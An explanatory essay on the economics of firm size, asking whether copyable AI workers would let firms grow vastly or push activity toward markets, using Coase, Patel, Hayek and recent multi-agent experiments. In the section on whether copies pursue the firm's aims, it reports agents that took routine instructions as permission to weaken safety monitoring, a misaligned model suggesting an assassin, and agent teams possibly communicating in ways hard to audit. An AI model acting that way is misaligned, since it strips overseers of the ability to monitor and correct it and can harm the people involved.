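# Will AI Remove the Limits on Firm Size?

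## What limits the size of a firm, and why might AI workers lift the limits?

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why companies exist, what they do for themselves and what they buy from others, and how large they grow. It goes back to Ronald Coase, a British economist who won the Nobel prize in 1991. When Coase was a student, his professor taught that prices coordinate production without anyone in charge, yet the economy was full of managers whose job was to coordinate. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist at all if markets work so well, and why one big firm does not carry on all production if firms can do some things more cheaply than markets.

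AI has revived the second question. Several writers argue that AI workers would weaken the forces that stop firms from growing, because a company could copy these workers at will and keep them all working toward the same aims. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument most fully. It concerns fully automated firms, in which AI systems do all the work, including management, and it assumes future AI that can do nearly any job a person can. Evidence about the AI that companies use now is therefore only indirectly relevant.

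### Coase's stopping rule

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he listed them: finding out prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting what is bought and settling disputes. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by replacing a long series of contracts with a single one, in which an employee agrees, for a wage, to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. A worker then moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, not because a price has changed. The arrangement is most useful when the buyer cannot say in advance exactly what he will need, so it matters more for labour than for goods.

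Organisation costs are the costs of directing, informing, monitoring and motivating the people who work inside a firm. Coase thought that these costs rise as a firm takes on more, because management runs into diminishing returns, managers make more mistakes about where to put people and machines, and new activities tend to be farther away from the old ones or less like them. He added that some people would rather head a small business than a department of a large one, so a large firm may have to pay more for them. A firm therefore expands up to its boundary, the point where organising one more transaction inside costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

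Organisation costs rise as a firm grows, for four reasons that matter to the argument about AI. First, employees have their own aims, and can pursue them at the firm's expense when they know more about their work than their boss does (the principal-agent problem). Second, communication is slow. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred, and the layers of management that spare them from doing so cause delay and lose detail. Third, much of what a good worker knows is hard to write down, so the firm has to pass it on through years of training. Fourth, the chief executive has the same number of hours in the day however large the firm is.

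To illustrate the rule, suppose that the nth activity a firm takes on costs 2 + 0.5n to organise inside, while any activity costs 10 on the market. The first activity costs 2.5 inside, so the firm keeps it. The sixteenth costs exactly 10, and the firm stops there because the seventeenth would cost 10.5, more than the market price. It stops even though its sixteen activities cost only 6.25 each on average.

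| What AI changes | Cost of the nth activity inside | Cost on the market | Firm stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 0.5n | 10 | 16 activities |
| Halves the slope | 2 + 0.25n | 10 | 32 activities |
| Halves every cost, the market's included | 1 + 0.25n | 5 | 16 activities |
| Halves inside costs, cuts the market's to 3 | 1 + 0.25n | 3 | 8 activities |

In the last two rows organising costs half as much, but the firm has not grown, and in the last it has shrunk by half. This is because a firm's size depends on the cost of organising relative to the cost of using the market. In his main text, Coase gives the telephone and the telegraph as inventions that tend to enlarge firms. He adds in a footnote that most inventions change both sets of costs, and that firms will get smaller if the telephone reduces the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising. Taxes can also shift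 the balance. A sales tax makes firms larger than they would otherwise be, because it applies to a purchase from a supplier but not to the same work done in-house.

Lowering the fixed part of the inside cost from 2 to zero would expand the firm only from 16 activities to 20. If the slope fell to zero instead, the thousandth activity would be as easy to organise as the first, and the firm would never reach a stopping point. Cheap AI labour alone would therefore not produce Coase's one big firm. AI would also have to change how costs rise with size, and the case for very large automated firms depends mostly on that change.

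"Larger" also needs a measure. Coase measured a firm by its range of activities, so a firm grows when it organises transactions it could have left to the market. Other people count employees, sales or market value, which is what investors would pay for the whole company. These measures usually move together, but not always. A carmaker that starts making its own tyres widens its range of activities without selling more cars. If software makes the tyres and replaces half the office staff, headcount falls while the range of activities grows. A fully automated firm can have large sales but no employees in the usual sense.

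### Patel's automated firm

Patel set out the fullest version of the case in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had reviewed the arguments for explosive economic growth from AI. He called it casual speculation and was 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He was imagining descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a human can. He complained that people picture a very clever assistant for everyone and overlook what follows from the assistant being software.

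First, AI workers could be copied. Firms now spend years finding and training good people. An AI firm would pay once to train an excellent engineer, then run as many copies as it had chips for, each with the original's skill and judgement. Because the firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give them far deeper expertise than it gives any employee. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and set it on a thousand projects. Copying would also solve the problem of passing on knowledge that is hard to teach, because each copy would already have it.

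Copying managers would change more than copying engineers. Patel imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer's message. The attention available from top management would then grow with the number of chips. Because the same mind would fill every post, Patel concludes that the principal-agent problem inside the firm would vanish. He assumes that the original AI pursues the company's interest. The copies would share the original's aims, but whether those match the owners' aims depends on how well the developers trained it. Patel also expects the gap in knowledge between AI managers and shareholders to widen.

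Merging would bring what separate copies have learned back into one model. The real Pichai sees Google through dashboards and filtered reports. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything its copies had seen, much as Tesla's driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers. The copies might send it written summaries or pass on their internal numerical states directly, or the firm might edit the central model's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Merging is meant to fix communication that is slow and loses information, and Patel expects almost no miscommunication ever again. But he also notes in a footnote that having to fit a thought into a limited string of symbols forces the sender to work out what matters, so an AI firm might want to keep that constraint.

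If a firm pays only for computing time when it fills a post, it can spend most where decisions are worth most. Patel thinks Google might sensibly pay $100 billion a year to run its central model, which could simulate alternative five-year plans or predict how a regulator would respond to a takeover. The aim would be to reduce the mistakes that, in Coase's account, managers make as firms grow. Patel offers the figure as a plausible guess, without a calculation, and it is not known whether judgement about markets improves in proportion to the computing used.

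Using the central model to run a warehouse would be expensive, so a firm would use distillation, which means training a smaller or more specialised model to reproduce what a larger one can do. Patel expects the smaller models to specialise in skills and tacit knowledge, which take up a lot of room in a model, and to share most of their factual knowledge, which takes up little. He points out that Llama-7B, a small language model, already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert has. If he is right, a firm could add activities unlike its existing ones without the extra cost that Coase expected.

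Patel calls the last difference the most profound. He quotes Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, who asked why excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that companies consist of people, who cannot be copied, so a company cannot reproduce its culture elsewhere and may not even maintain it internally. An AI firm could copy its workers and reproduce its culture with them. Investors who think Elon Musk is unusually good at building hardware companies cannot give a hundred copies of him $100 million each and send each one into a different industry, but they could do this with an AI equivalent. Such copying would remove a limit on how far a good way of working can spread. It is less clear that it would make firms larger, since a hundred successful copies could just as well be a hundred separate companies.

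Patel then asks why a firm would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needs and do the job itself. He expects firms to become much larger, but he does not think it inevitable that one of them will absorb the economy. He agrees with Branwen that a firm's internal plans still need the outside test of profit and loss.

Two points in Patel's own reasoning suggest that the step from capable AI firms to vast ones is weaker than the steps before it. First, he invokes Coase for the idea that firms grow as their internal costs fall, and then says that AI firms will have far lower costs than human firms. But Coase compared the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it from outside. A firm of AIs could easily coordinate better than a firm of people and still find it cheaper to buy from another firm of AIs, as in the last row of the table. Second, Patel expects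 that when anyone can spin up skilled labour, a company's advantage will lie in its data and intellectual property. General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's, but without theft it could not get Tesla's driving model or the hours of driving behind it. In that case, it could not replicate Tesla internally either, and would have to buy the company or buy from it.

### Minds with one set of aims

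The idea that shared aims would let organisations outgrow today's limits is older than language models. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher on the long-term effects of AI, applied it to emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He asked what would happen if groups of these copies were ready to sacrifice themselves for a common purpose, and called such groups superorganisms, after ant colonies and the like.

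Part of the advantage he saw was productivity. A firm could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a copy for an hour's work, then delete it and start a fresh one, so it never paid for a tired worker. It could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep the best. His method for producing trusted staff bears on organisation costs. Copies begin with the motives of the original, so an employer could put some of them through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests, and inspect their software directly, to learn where their loyalties lay. Because experience might later change a copy's values, members of a superorganism would consent to deletion after a limited time. New copies of the tested original would replace them, so any number of workers could have the same stable motives.

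Shulman thought groups of this kind could easily come to dominate an unregulated market, since a modest advantage in productivity would let them outbid other emulations for computers. He explains how an employer would check loyalty and stop it from drifting, whereas Patel assumes loyalty. Shulman's method requires workers who accept deletion. He was also writing about copied human minds, and the same tests might not reveal as much about an AI trained from scratch.

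Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and decision theory, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) was based on a tradeoff between the savings that come with size and the difficulty of coordinating people. A large firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales, and when two monopolies in a supply chain merge, one no longer has to pay the other's markup, so they can sell more at a lower price. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing at a certain size. Dai argued that if every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, a firm would avoid nearly all the coordination costs that come from differing values, such as office politics, monitoring and auditing, and deals that fail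 because each side hides what it knows. On efficiency grounds alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. In the earlier example, this amounts to setting the slope close to zero. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already made a similar point about AI systems whose parts have no preferences of their own.

In the comments on Dai's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that aligned workers would remove principal-agent costs but doubted that these were the main ones. In the large companies where he had worked, his aims had not conflicted with the company's. But the company's plan was huge and complicated, and explaining all of it to everyone might be expensive even if everyone was loyal. Dai replied that a firm could then run its divisions almost as separate companies, with the centre stepping in only where coordination was worthwhile, for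 instance to make the divisions charge each other efficient prices. Shah came to think that differing aims were the larger problem. Dai kept some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. Dai also noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets on theoretical grounds, and called this a cautionary tale for arguments like his own.

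In the same thread, Shah suggested that if developers optimise each AI service for its own task, principal-agent problems will probably return between the services. Dai agreed, but thought that copies of one AGI could specialise and still keep the aims of the whole. He saw a trade-off for emulations, because a firm that gives each job to the best-suited brain ends up with a staff of different people who have to coordinate with one another. The size of the gain therefore depends on whether specialised versions of one AI, such as Patel's distilled specialists, keep its aims. None of these writers had evidence to settle that technical question.

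Shulman's later interviews are about AI that developers train, which he expects to enter management. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he said large models would work as researchers and managers and hand easier tasks to swarms of smaller models, because it would be wasteful to use a giant model for a job that one a hundredth of its size can do. He also expected AIs to manage human workers as executives and coaches. In the second part of the interview, he was speaking of soldiers, police and officials, not employees, when he said that people could create AIs with almost any loyalty they liked if an AI's underlying motives become as easy to set as its displayed behaviour is now.

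He came closest to discussing the automated firm a year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Asked whether companies would be slow to hand decisions over to AI, Shulman said management jobs are "some of the juiciest places to apply AI", because the pay and the returns to good management are both high. He argued that if letting an AI run a business earns more for stockholders, or keeps the business from going bankrupt, the incentive to do so is very strong. He thought a law reserving certain decisions for people would have limited effect, since a human could rubber-stamp whatever the AI advisers proposed. The programme's introduction goes further and describes companies that AIs operate entirely and that drive slower, human-led rivals out of business. These remarks concern who will manage firms, and a firm could give every management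 job to an AI without changing its boundary.

### When full automation might arrive

All of this depends on AI that can do nearly any job, and the people behind the 2025 essay now disagree about when that will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects automated research to then make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

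His main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and knack for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which found that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled within a year, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. But he has not concluded that present models can staff a firm. In a follow-up on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalled that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he called it totally wrong to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The merging step in his essay requires those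 learning abilities.

Erdil, who helped to develop the essay and now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted on 27 November. He is doubtful about the feedback loop because AI research could advance rapidly through software alone only if better AIs kept getting much more progress out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, through many rounds of improvement. He gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence does not support a higher figure. His date is also for a somewhat different event, the automation of all work, which a firm with no human staff would require. Patel's 2030 is for AI that equals the best experts in every field.

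## Would a firm staffed only by AI still hit limits?

Economists who have modelled an economy of capable AI agree with much of what Patel says. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, called his essay "important throughout" and raised no objection. The formal models are more useful than this praise because they show which property of AI would have to improve before firms outgrew their present limits.

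### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much of what people need to know to make good economic decisions is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. He concluded that no central planner could collect this knowledge, so the person on the spot should decide. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) start from his argument and ask what happens if AI can record this knowledge and send it to headquarters.

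Their model is about who should own the assets in a business such as a chain of cafés. No contract can specify every useful effort, such as a manager's effort to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She will make that effort only if she expects to share in the result, and her share depends on what she could earn if she and headquarters fell out. If headquarters owns the café, she has nothing to fall back on, so she tries less hard than she would if she owned it. But headquarters may be able to make all the cafés more valuable by running them together.

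As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, she should own the café. Owning the ovens gives her an extra reason to invest, but it gives headquarters none, because headquarters cannot use them profitably without her. Once AI can write the knowledge down, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and the gains from running the cafés together start to matter. Simpler software had some of this effect in the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

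Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it knows. Suppose there are N units and headquarters can process information about only K of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value she could achieve without headquarters. N/K appears because headquarters weakens the incentives of all N managers but coordinates only K of their units. The thresholds for α = 0.2 are as follows.

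| Units (N) | Units headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 |

With ten cafés and the capacity to follow two, joint direction would have to make effort more than six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, a gain of about a quarter is enough. The last two rows matter more for Patel's argument. If capacity stays at ten while the chain grows to a hundred, the threshold rises to 12, but if capacity grows with the chain, size is no obstacle. Patel answers that a firm can always buy more chips for its central model.

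The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also do better below the threshold. A more serious limitation is that the model gives the gain λ only to units under common ownership, so independent cafés whose AI agents coordinated by contract would get none of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that knowledge could also move from headquarters to the units, which would help independent owners, but they expect centralisation to do better where the units depend heavily on one another.

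### Why the change could be sudden

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review the usual explanations for why firms stop growing and judge that the obstacles seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. They expect firms staffed by AI to grow in both scale and scope. Scale could grow because AI workers generate training data as they work, and what one learns can improve all the others. Scope, the range of industries a firm works in, could grow because skills learned in one field may transfer to another and because AI may make it cheaper to keep very different capabilities in one company.

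Hadfield and Koh base their argument about scope on *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023). Firms in that model hold scarce capabilities and can merge, split or acquire capabilities that no firm yet holds. Chen and colleagues look for arrangements in which no firm would gain from any of these moves, and calculate upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm. As different markets come to value the same capabilities, the bounds jump. Hadfield and Koh argue that when AI also lowers organisation costs, an economy of many specialised firms could suddenly become one with a few large firms active in many industries. If they are right, the absence of such firms today is weak evidence about what will happen later.

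Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a model published by Google DeepMind researchers in October, separate two things that AI could get better at. Competence is skill at the work itself. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or pulling in different directions. In their worked example, output per worker is highest in a firm with

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

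workers, where c measures coordination. At a human level of 0.75 the best size is six. It is 174 at 0.99, and at 1 or above there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive. Competence does not appear in the formula, so more skilled workers raise a firm's output without raising its best size. The particular numbers are only illustrative, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. Andrew Koh also co-wrote both of the other works on tipping, so the three do not confirm one another independently.

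In the model, Patel's vast firm requires AI workers whose coordination is close to or above 1. Imas and colleagues leave open whether AI will reach that level.

### Whether copies work well together

Before language models existed, Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". Both evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. He also doubted that values are a small, separate file that every part of a large mind can share. When the parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift too, and finding and correcting the drift could be expensive.

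Hanson objected that copies that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind that keeps all the adaptations. A firm could avoid the problem by using only fresh copies of a single generalist, but the generalist that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman wanted from shared values, and do so more cheaply. He conceded that copies trained for one range of tasks would find it easier to work together, so organisations might be somewhat larger than today's.

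He was writing about emulated brains, and trained models have an advantage over them. Copies of a model share internal representations, and Imas and colleagues point out that the copies can pass on an entire codebase or a full record of their reasoning, whereas people pass on a summary. Researchers have begun to measure how much this helps teams of AI agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps.

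According to Imas and colleagues, Mert Cemri and colleagues found in 2025 that early teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost context when handing over work, or did not check the work properly.

Kim, Gu and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in December 2025. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team, with up to four agents each, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, because one agent could search company filings while another read the news. On a planning task in Minecraft, agents working independently scored 70% lower than the single agent. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object, whereas a team divided these steps and spent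 much of its budget on messages. On average, using a team lowered scores by 0.3%. Teams tended to lower scores when a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time.

However, Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same total computing budget, so each agent they added left less for the others. A firm that adds AI workers would normally add computing too. The newest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models now outperform all three.

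*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) tested teams whose computing power grew with their numbers. Copies of GPT-5.6-sol had six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. With no manager, the agents chose their own tasks, posted what they learned and merged their work into a shared codebase. Across five programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

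A thousand agents can now work on one project and do better than a hundred, which the results from 2025 gave little reason to expect. But the returns fell steeply. On pandoc, the first 127 extra agents added an average of 0.13 percentage points each, and the next 896 added less than 0.005 each. The largest team also developed its own division of labour, with several agents integrating other agents' code, which is useful work but also an organisation cost.

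Other experiments from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covered 25,000 tasks and found no significant loss of quality as teams grew from 4 to 256 agents, although weaker models did better with a structure imposed from outside. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams beat single agents but cost substantially more to run. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the size of a web-development team from 1 to 32 agents and found that each agent had the least text to process in a team of around eight. They used the Chinese model Kimi K2 and did not measure quality in this part of the study, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

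Imas and colleagues add that OpenAI researchers, who have run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, still find it hard to make them cooperate. In training, the agents tend to end up working separately. Test scores measure output imperfectly, since the last tests are probably the hardest to pass, but in none of these experiments did output per agent keep rising as the team grew. On this evidence, coordination among AI agents is improving but still below the threshold.

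Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw a different lesson from the early failures. If one strong agent with good tools can beat a team, a firm may be able to give more of its decisions to a single agent and have less to coordinate. This would support centralisation, but not through the many copies that Patel describes.

### Whether copies pursue the firm's aims

Patel expects the principal-agent problem inside the firm to disappear, which requires AI workers to pursue the firm's goals. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that developers specify in training to a contract. Neither can cover every situation, so owners cannot be sure what goals an AI is pursuing. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code. When a user described trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions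 as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* warns that a team of agents may behave in ways nobody intended even if each agent is aligned, because errors can spread as agents delegate work and because agents may develop ways of communicating that people find hard to audit. Its experiments did not evaluate safety, so they don't show whether this happens.

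Human firms have the same problem, but an AI firm would have better tools to deal with it. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas developers can try to train an AI that has no reason to shirk. A firm could also examine one AI thoroughly before copying it, as Shulman proposed for emulations.

But if the examination misses a fault, every copy will have it. Suppose a worker and a reviewer each miss one mistake in ten. If they miss mistakes independently, one in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer is a copy of the worker and misses the same mistakes, one in ten gets past both. Hadfield and Koh expect AI errors to be more correlated than human ones, both within a firm and across firms that use the same AI. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall in share prices that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

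But copies do not always make the same mistake. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, all the workers were the same model with the same instructions. After several of them had approved a change to a program, another found a case in which the change failed, and the worker that wrote it corrected it. Checking also helped in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams of independent agents but only 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. Those figures refer to extra computing work, and the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. A firm could reduce the risk further by using a different model as the reviewer, but it would then have a staff of different minds again, which Dai hoped a single AGI would avoid.

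### Losing prices and the test of profit

Hayek joined an argument that Ludwig von Mises began in 1920. Mises held that unless private owners trade machines and materials, these goods have no genuine market prices, and a planner cannot tell which use of them is worth most. Better data collection may answer Hayek's point about local knowledge, but it does not answer Mises's point about prices. A firm that owned every steel mill and every steel user could know everything about its furnaces and still have no outside price for steel.

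A firm that makes its own steel can still look up the market price and compare it with its own costs, as long as other companies buy and sell steel. This becomes seriously difficult only when a single firm has absorbed most of the trade. Mises's argument is therefore strong against one firm running the whole economy, but much weaker against firms ten times the size of today's largest.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that a company is a fast learning process inside a slow one. Inside the company, managers plan using measures such as the number of daily users, which give quick feedback but can be wrong. Outside, the market eventually bankrupts companies that lose money. Bankruptcy provides very little information, because a company may make billions of decisions and learn only at the end that it failed, not which decisions were at fault.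 But a company that keeps losing money can't avoid bankruptcy forever, whatever its internal measures show. A company that can delay it may pursue the wrong goal for years, and Branwen notes that one as large as Sears can take decades to fail.

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, make all the key decisions for a small shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the shop failed to make a profit and that the model made some comically bad choices. Anthropic retired that model in February 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

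Branwen also gives the best reply to his own argument. Soviet planners could not optimise an economy with millions of variables, but technology companies now routinely solve planning problems of that size, and he sees little sign that they are replacing their internal plans with internal markets. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that an AI firm could run a contest among its departments and give more money and computing power to those that perform well. This would work most reliably for departments that sell to outside customers. A department that supplies only other departments earns whatever the firm's internal prices allow, so its profits partly reflect the planners' own assumptions.

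### What more copies cannot buy

If a firm can copy workers freely, something else will become scarce. Suppose a drug takes four months to design and three years to test on patients. A million AI chemists could save at most the four months of design.

Customers can also limit a firm's size. Imas and colleagues include a niche market in which buyers will pay nothing for additional output once it reaches 200 units. Once AI coordination is good enough for one firm to supply the whole market, further improvements shrink the firm, measured by the number of agents it runs, because fewer agents can produce everything customers want.

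More data may also bring diminishing returns. Hadfield and Koh acknowledge this for ordinary prediction, but they think AI agents could keep improving with far more data than a person can use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people still do better in rare situations with little data to learn from, such as unusual medical cases, though they expect that advantage to shrink. They also list legal limits, including merger control, privacy rules that stop companies from pooling data, and licensing rules that require a human pilot or doctor.

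Physical distance also limits central control, because signals take time to travel. A trading program may have to run beside the exchange and make its own decisions, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. But a company can own a rover without steering it, so the delay is a reason to delegate decisions within a firm, not necessarily to have more firms.

The other bottlenecks also limit what additional copies can produce, but most do not determine how many companies should own the copies. A three-year drug trial takes a small company three years too. A shortage limits a firm's size when someone else controls the scarce resource and will not sell it, as with Tesla's driving data in Patel's example. A shortage of customers may even encourage a firm to enter another industry, where it can use its idle computing. Merger control, by contrast, restricts ownership directly, and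 it would constrain an AI firm that grew by buying its rivals, no matter how well its workers coordinated.

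## Do AI agents favour markets and tiny firms instead?

The case for vast automated firms depends on AI making work easier to organise inside a company. But an AI that can manage a warehouse can also find a supplier, negotiate the price and check the delivery. That makes it easier for a company to buy from others and gives it less reason to do the work itself. Some people therefore expect more trade between companies, and companies with hardly anyone in them, rather than Patel's giant firm.

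### Cheap agents in crowded markets

*The Coasean Singularity*, a 2025 book chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, examines the idea that AI agents could lower transaction costs so much that the line between firms and markets shifts sharply. An agent could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. It could collect many quotes at once. It could also bargain at length, because this uses only computing power. For example, it might start negotiating in January 2026 to rent a house for the summer of 2027.

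Once agents do these things well, Shahidi and colleagues expect "significant shifts" in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they do not say in which direction. They do not predict that markets will replace firms, though the chapter's title could suggest it. Most of the chapter concerns consumers and online platforms rather than companies choosing suppliers. They also set aside superintelligence, which they define as AI that is omniscient compared with people.

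They also expect new frictions, such as congestion. When AI writes a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, employers receive far more applications, spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers facing agents that compare every price may make their prices harder to compare. Many economists predicted that the internet would bring the prices of similar goods together, but it largely didn't. Agents could even widen the gaps by matching each buyer more closely to a particular product, which leaves its seller with less competition.

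Platforms are another obstacle. A shopper can bring her own agent to a website or use the one the website provides, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to a bowling alley's rental shoes. The website's agent has better access to its data but may steer her toward what the site is trying to sell. Her own agent doesn't have that conflict of interest, but the site can slow it down or block it. Platforms already use lawsuits, terms of service and technical rules for crawlers to keep agents away, and the internet company Cloudflare lets website owners charge agents for crawling their pages.

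These frictions are all transaction costs, so the cost of using a market may fall much less than the cost of an agent's time. They also arise mainly in dealings between strangers. When a factory orders parts from another division of its own company, fake identities and blocked agents are not a concern.

Agents will also find some purchases easier than others. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things and may be unable to list them all. A firm buying standard-grade steel is like the seller, while a firm that needs help with a product it has not yet designed is more like the buyer. Coase thought employment was most useful in the second case.

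### Why weak AI could shrink firms and strong AI enlarge them

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, do predict a direction, and it depends on how capable the AI is. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up some of the solver's time, even if she turns out not to know the answer. Suppose that a request takes a fraction h of her time and that workers can solve a share z of their problems alone. In the May 2025 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs show that one solver can then support

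n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. If each request takes a tenth of her time and workers solve 60% of problems alone, she can support 25 of them.

When AI is "basic", meaning it knows about as much as the people who do routine work, the best human solvers leave to supervise cheap AI workers, and the most knowledgeable human workers move up to replace them. The people still doing routine work need more help, so each solver can support fewer of them. If they solve only 50% of problems alone, a solver can support 20 of them instead of 25.

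"Advanced" AI knows as much as the solvers did. It takes over advising the least knowledgeable people, and the weakest human solvers go back to routine work, where they need less help than the workers already there. If this raises the share of problems that workers solve alone to 75%, one solver can support 40 workers. In the 2024 version, Ide and Talamàs conclude that basic AI makes firms smaller and less productive, and that advanced AI makes them larger and more productive. The percentages are only illustrations, but they show why firms might shrink for some years and then grow as the same technology improves.

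This result is about firms that still employ people. In the model, all copies of the AI have the same knowledge, so an AI supervisor could answer only the questions that an AI worker could already answer. No firm in the model therefore uses AI in both layers, and the only fully automated firm is a single agent working alone. Patel's firm needs a central AI that knows more than its cheaper copies, as it would if they were distilled from it. The firm might also gain from kinds of coordination that the model leaves out, such as dividing up a large project.

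### What computers did to firm size

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1987), Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin predicted that information technology would shift activity from firms to markets. They reasoned that an outside specialist can often make something more cheaply than a firm can, but finding and dealing with the specialist takes more coordination than instructing the firm's own staff. Computers lower the cost of coordination in both firms and markets, which helps markets more because they need more coordination.

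Suppose a part costs 6 to produce and 4 to arrange if a firm buys it from a supplier, and 8 to produce and 1 to arrange if the firm makes it itself. Making it is cheaper, because it costs 9 in total and buying costs 10. If computers halve both arranging costs, buying costs 8 and making costs 8.5, so the firm switches to the supplier.

AI could undo this, because the switch depends on the supplier's lower production cost. Patel expects a firm to be able to copy any skilled worker it needs. If that cut the firm's production cost from 8 to 6, making the part would cost 6.5 in total, and the firm would take the work back. The supplier would keep the business only if it had something the firm could not copy, such as a patent or a plant already running at full scale, or if agents made buying almost as simple as giving an order inside the firm.

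The early evidence on computers favoured the 1987 prediction. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994), Erik Brynjolfsson, Malone, Vijay Gurbaxani and Ajit Kambil compared investment in IT with average firm size across American industries, using data mainly from the late 1970s and the 1980s. Average firm size later fell in industries that invested more in IT, and the decline was greatest two to three years after the investment. This delay suggests that companies needed time to reorganise. But industry averages can't show whether the companies that bought the computers were the ones that shrank, because average size also falls when many small companies open.

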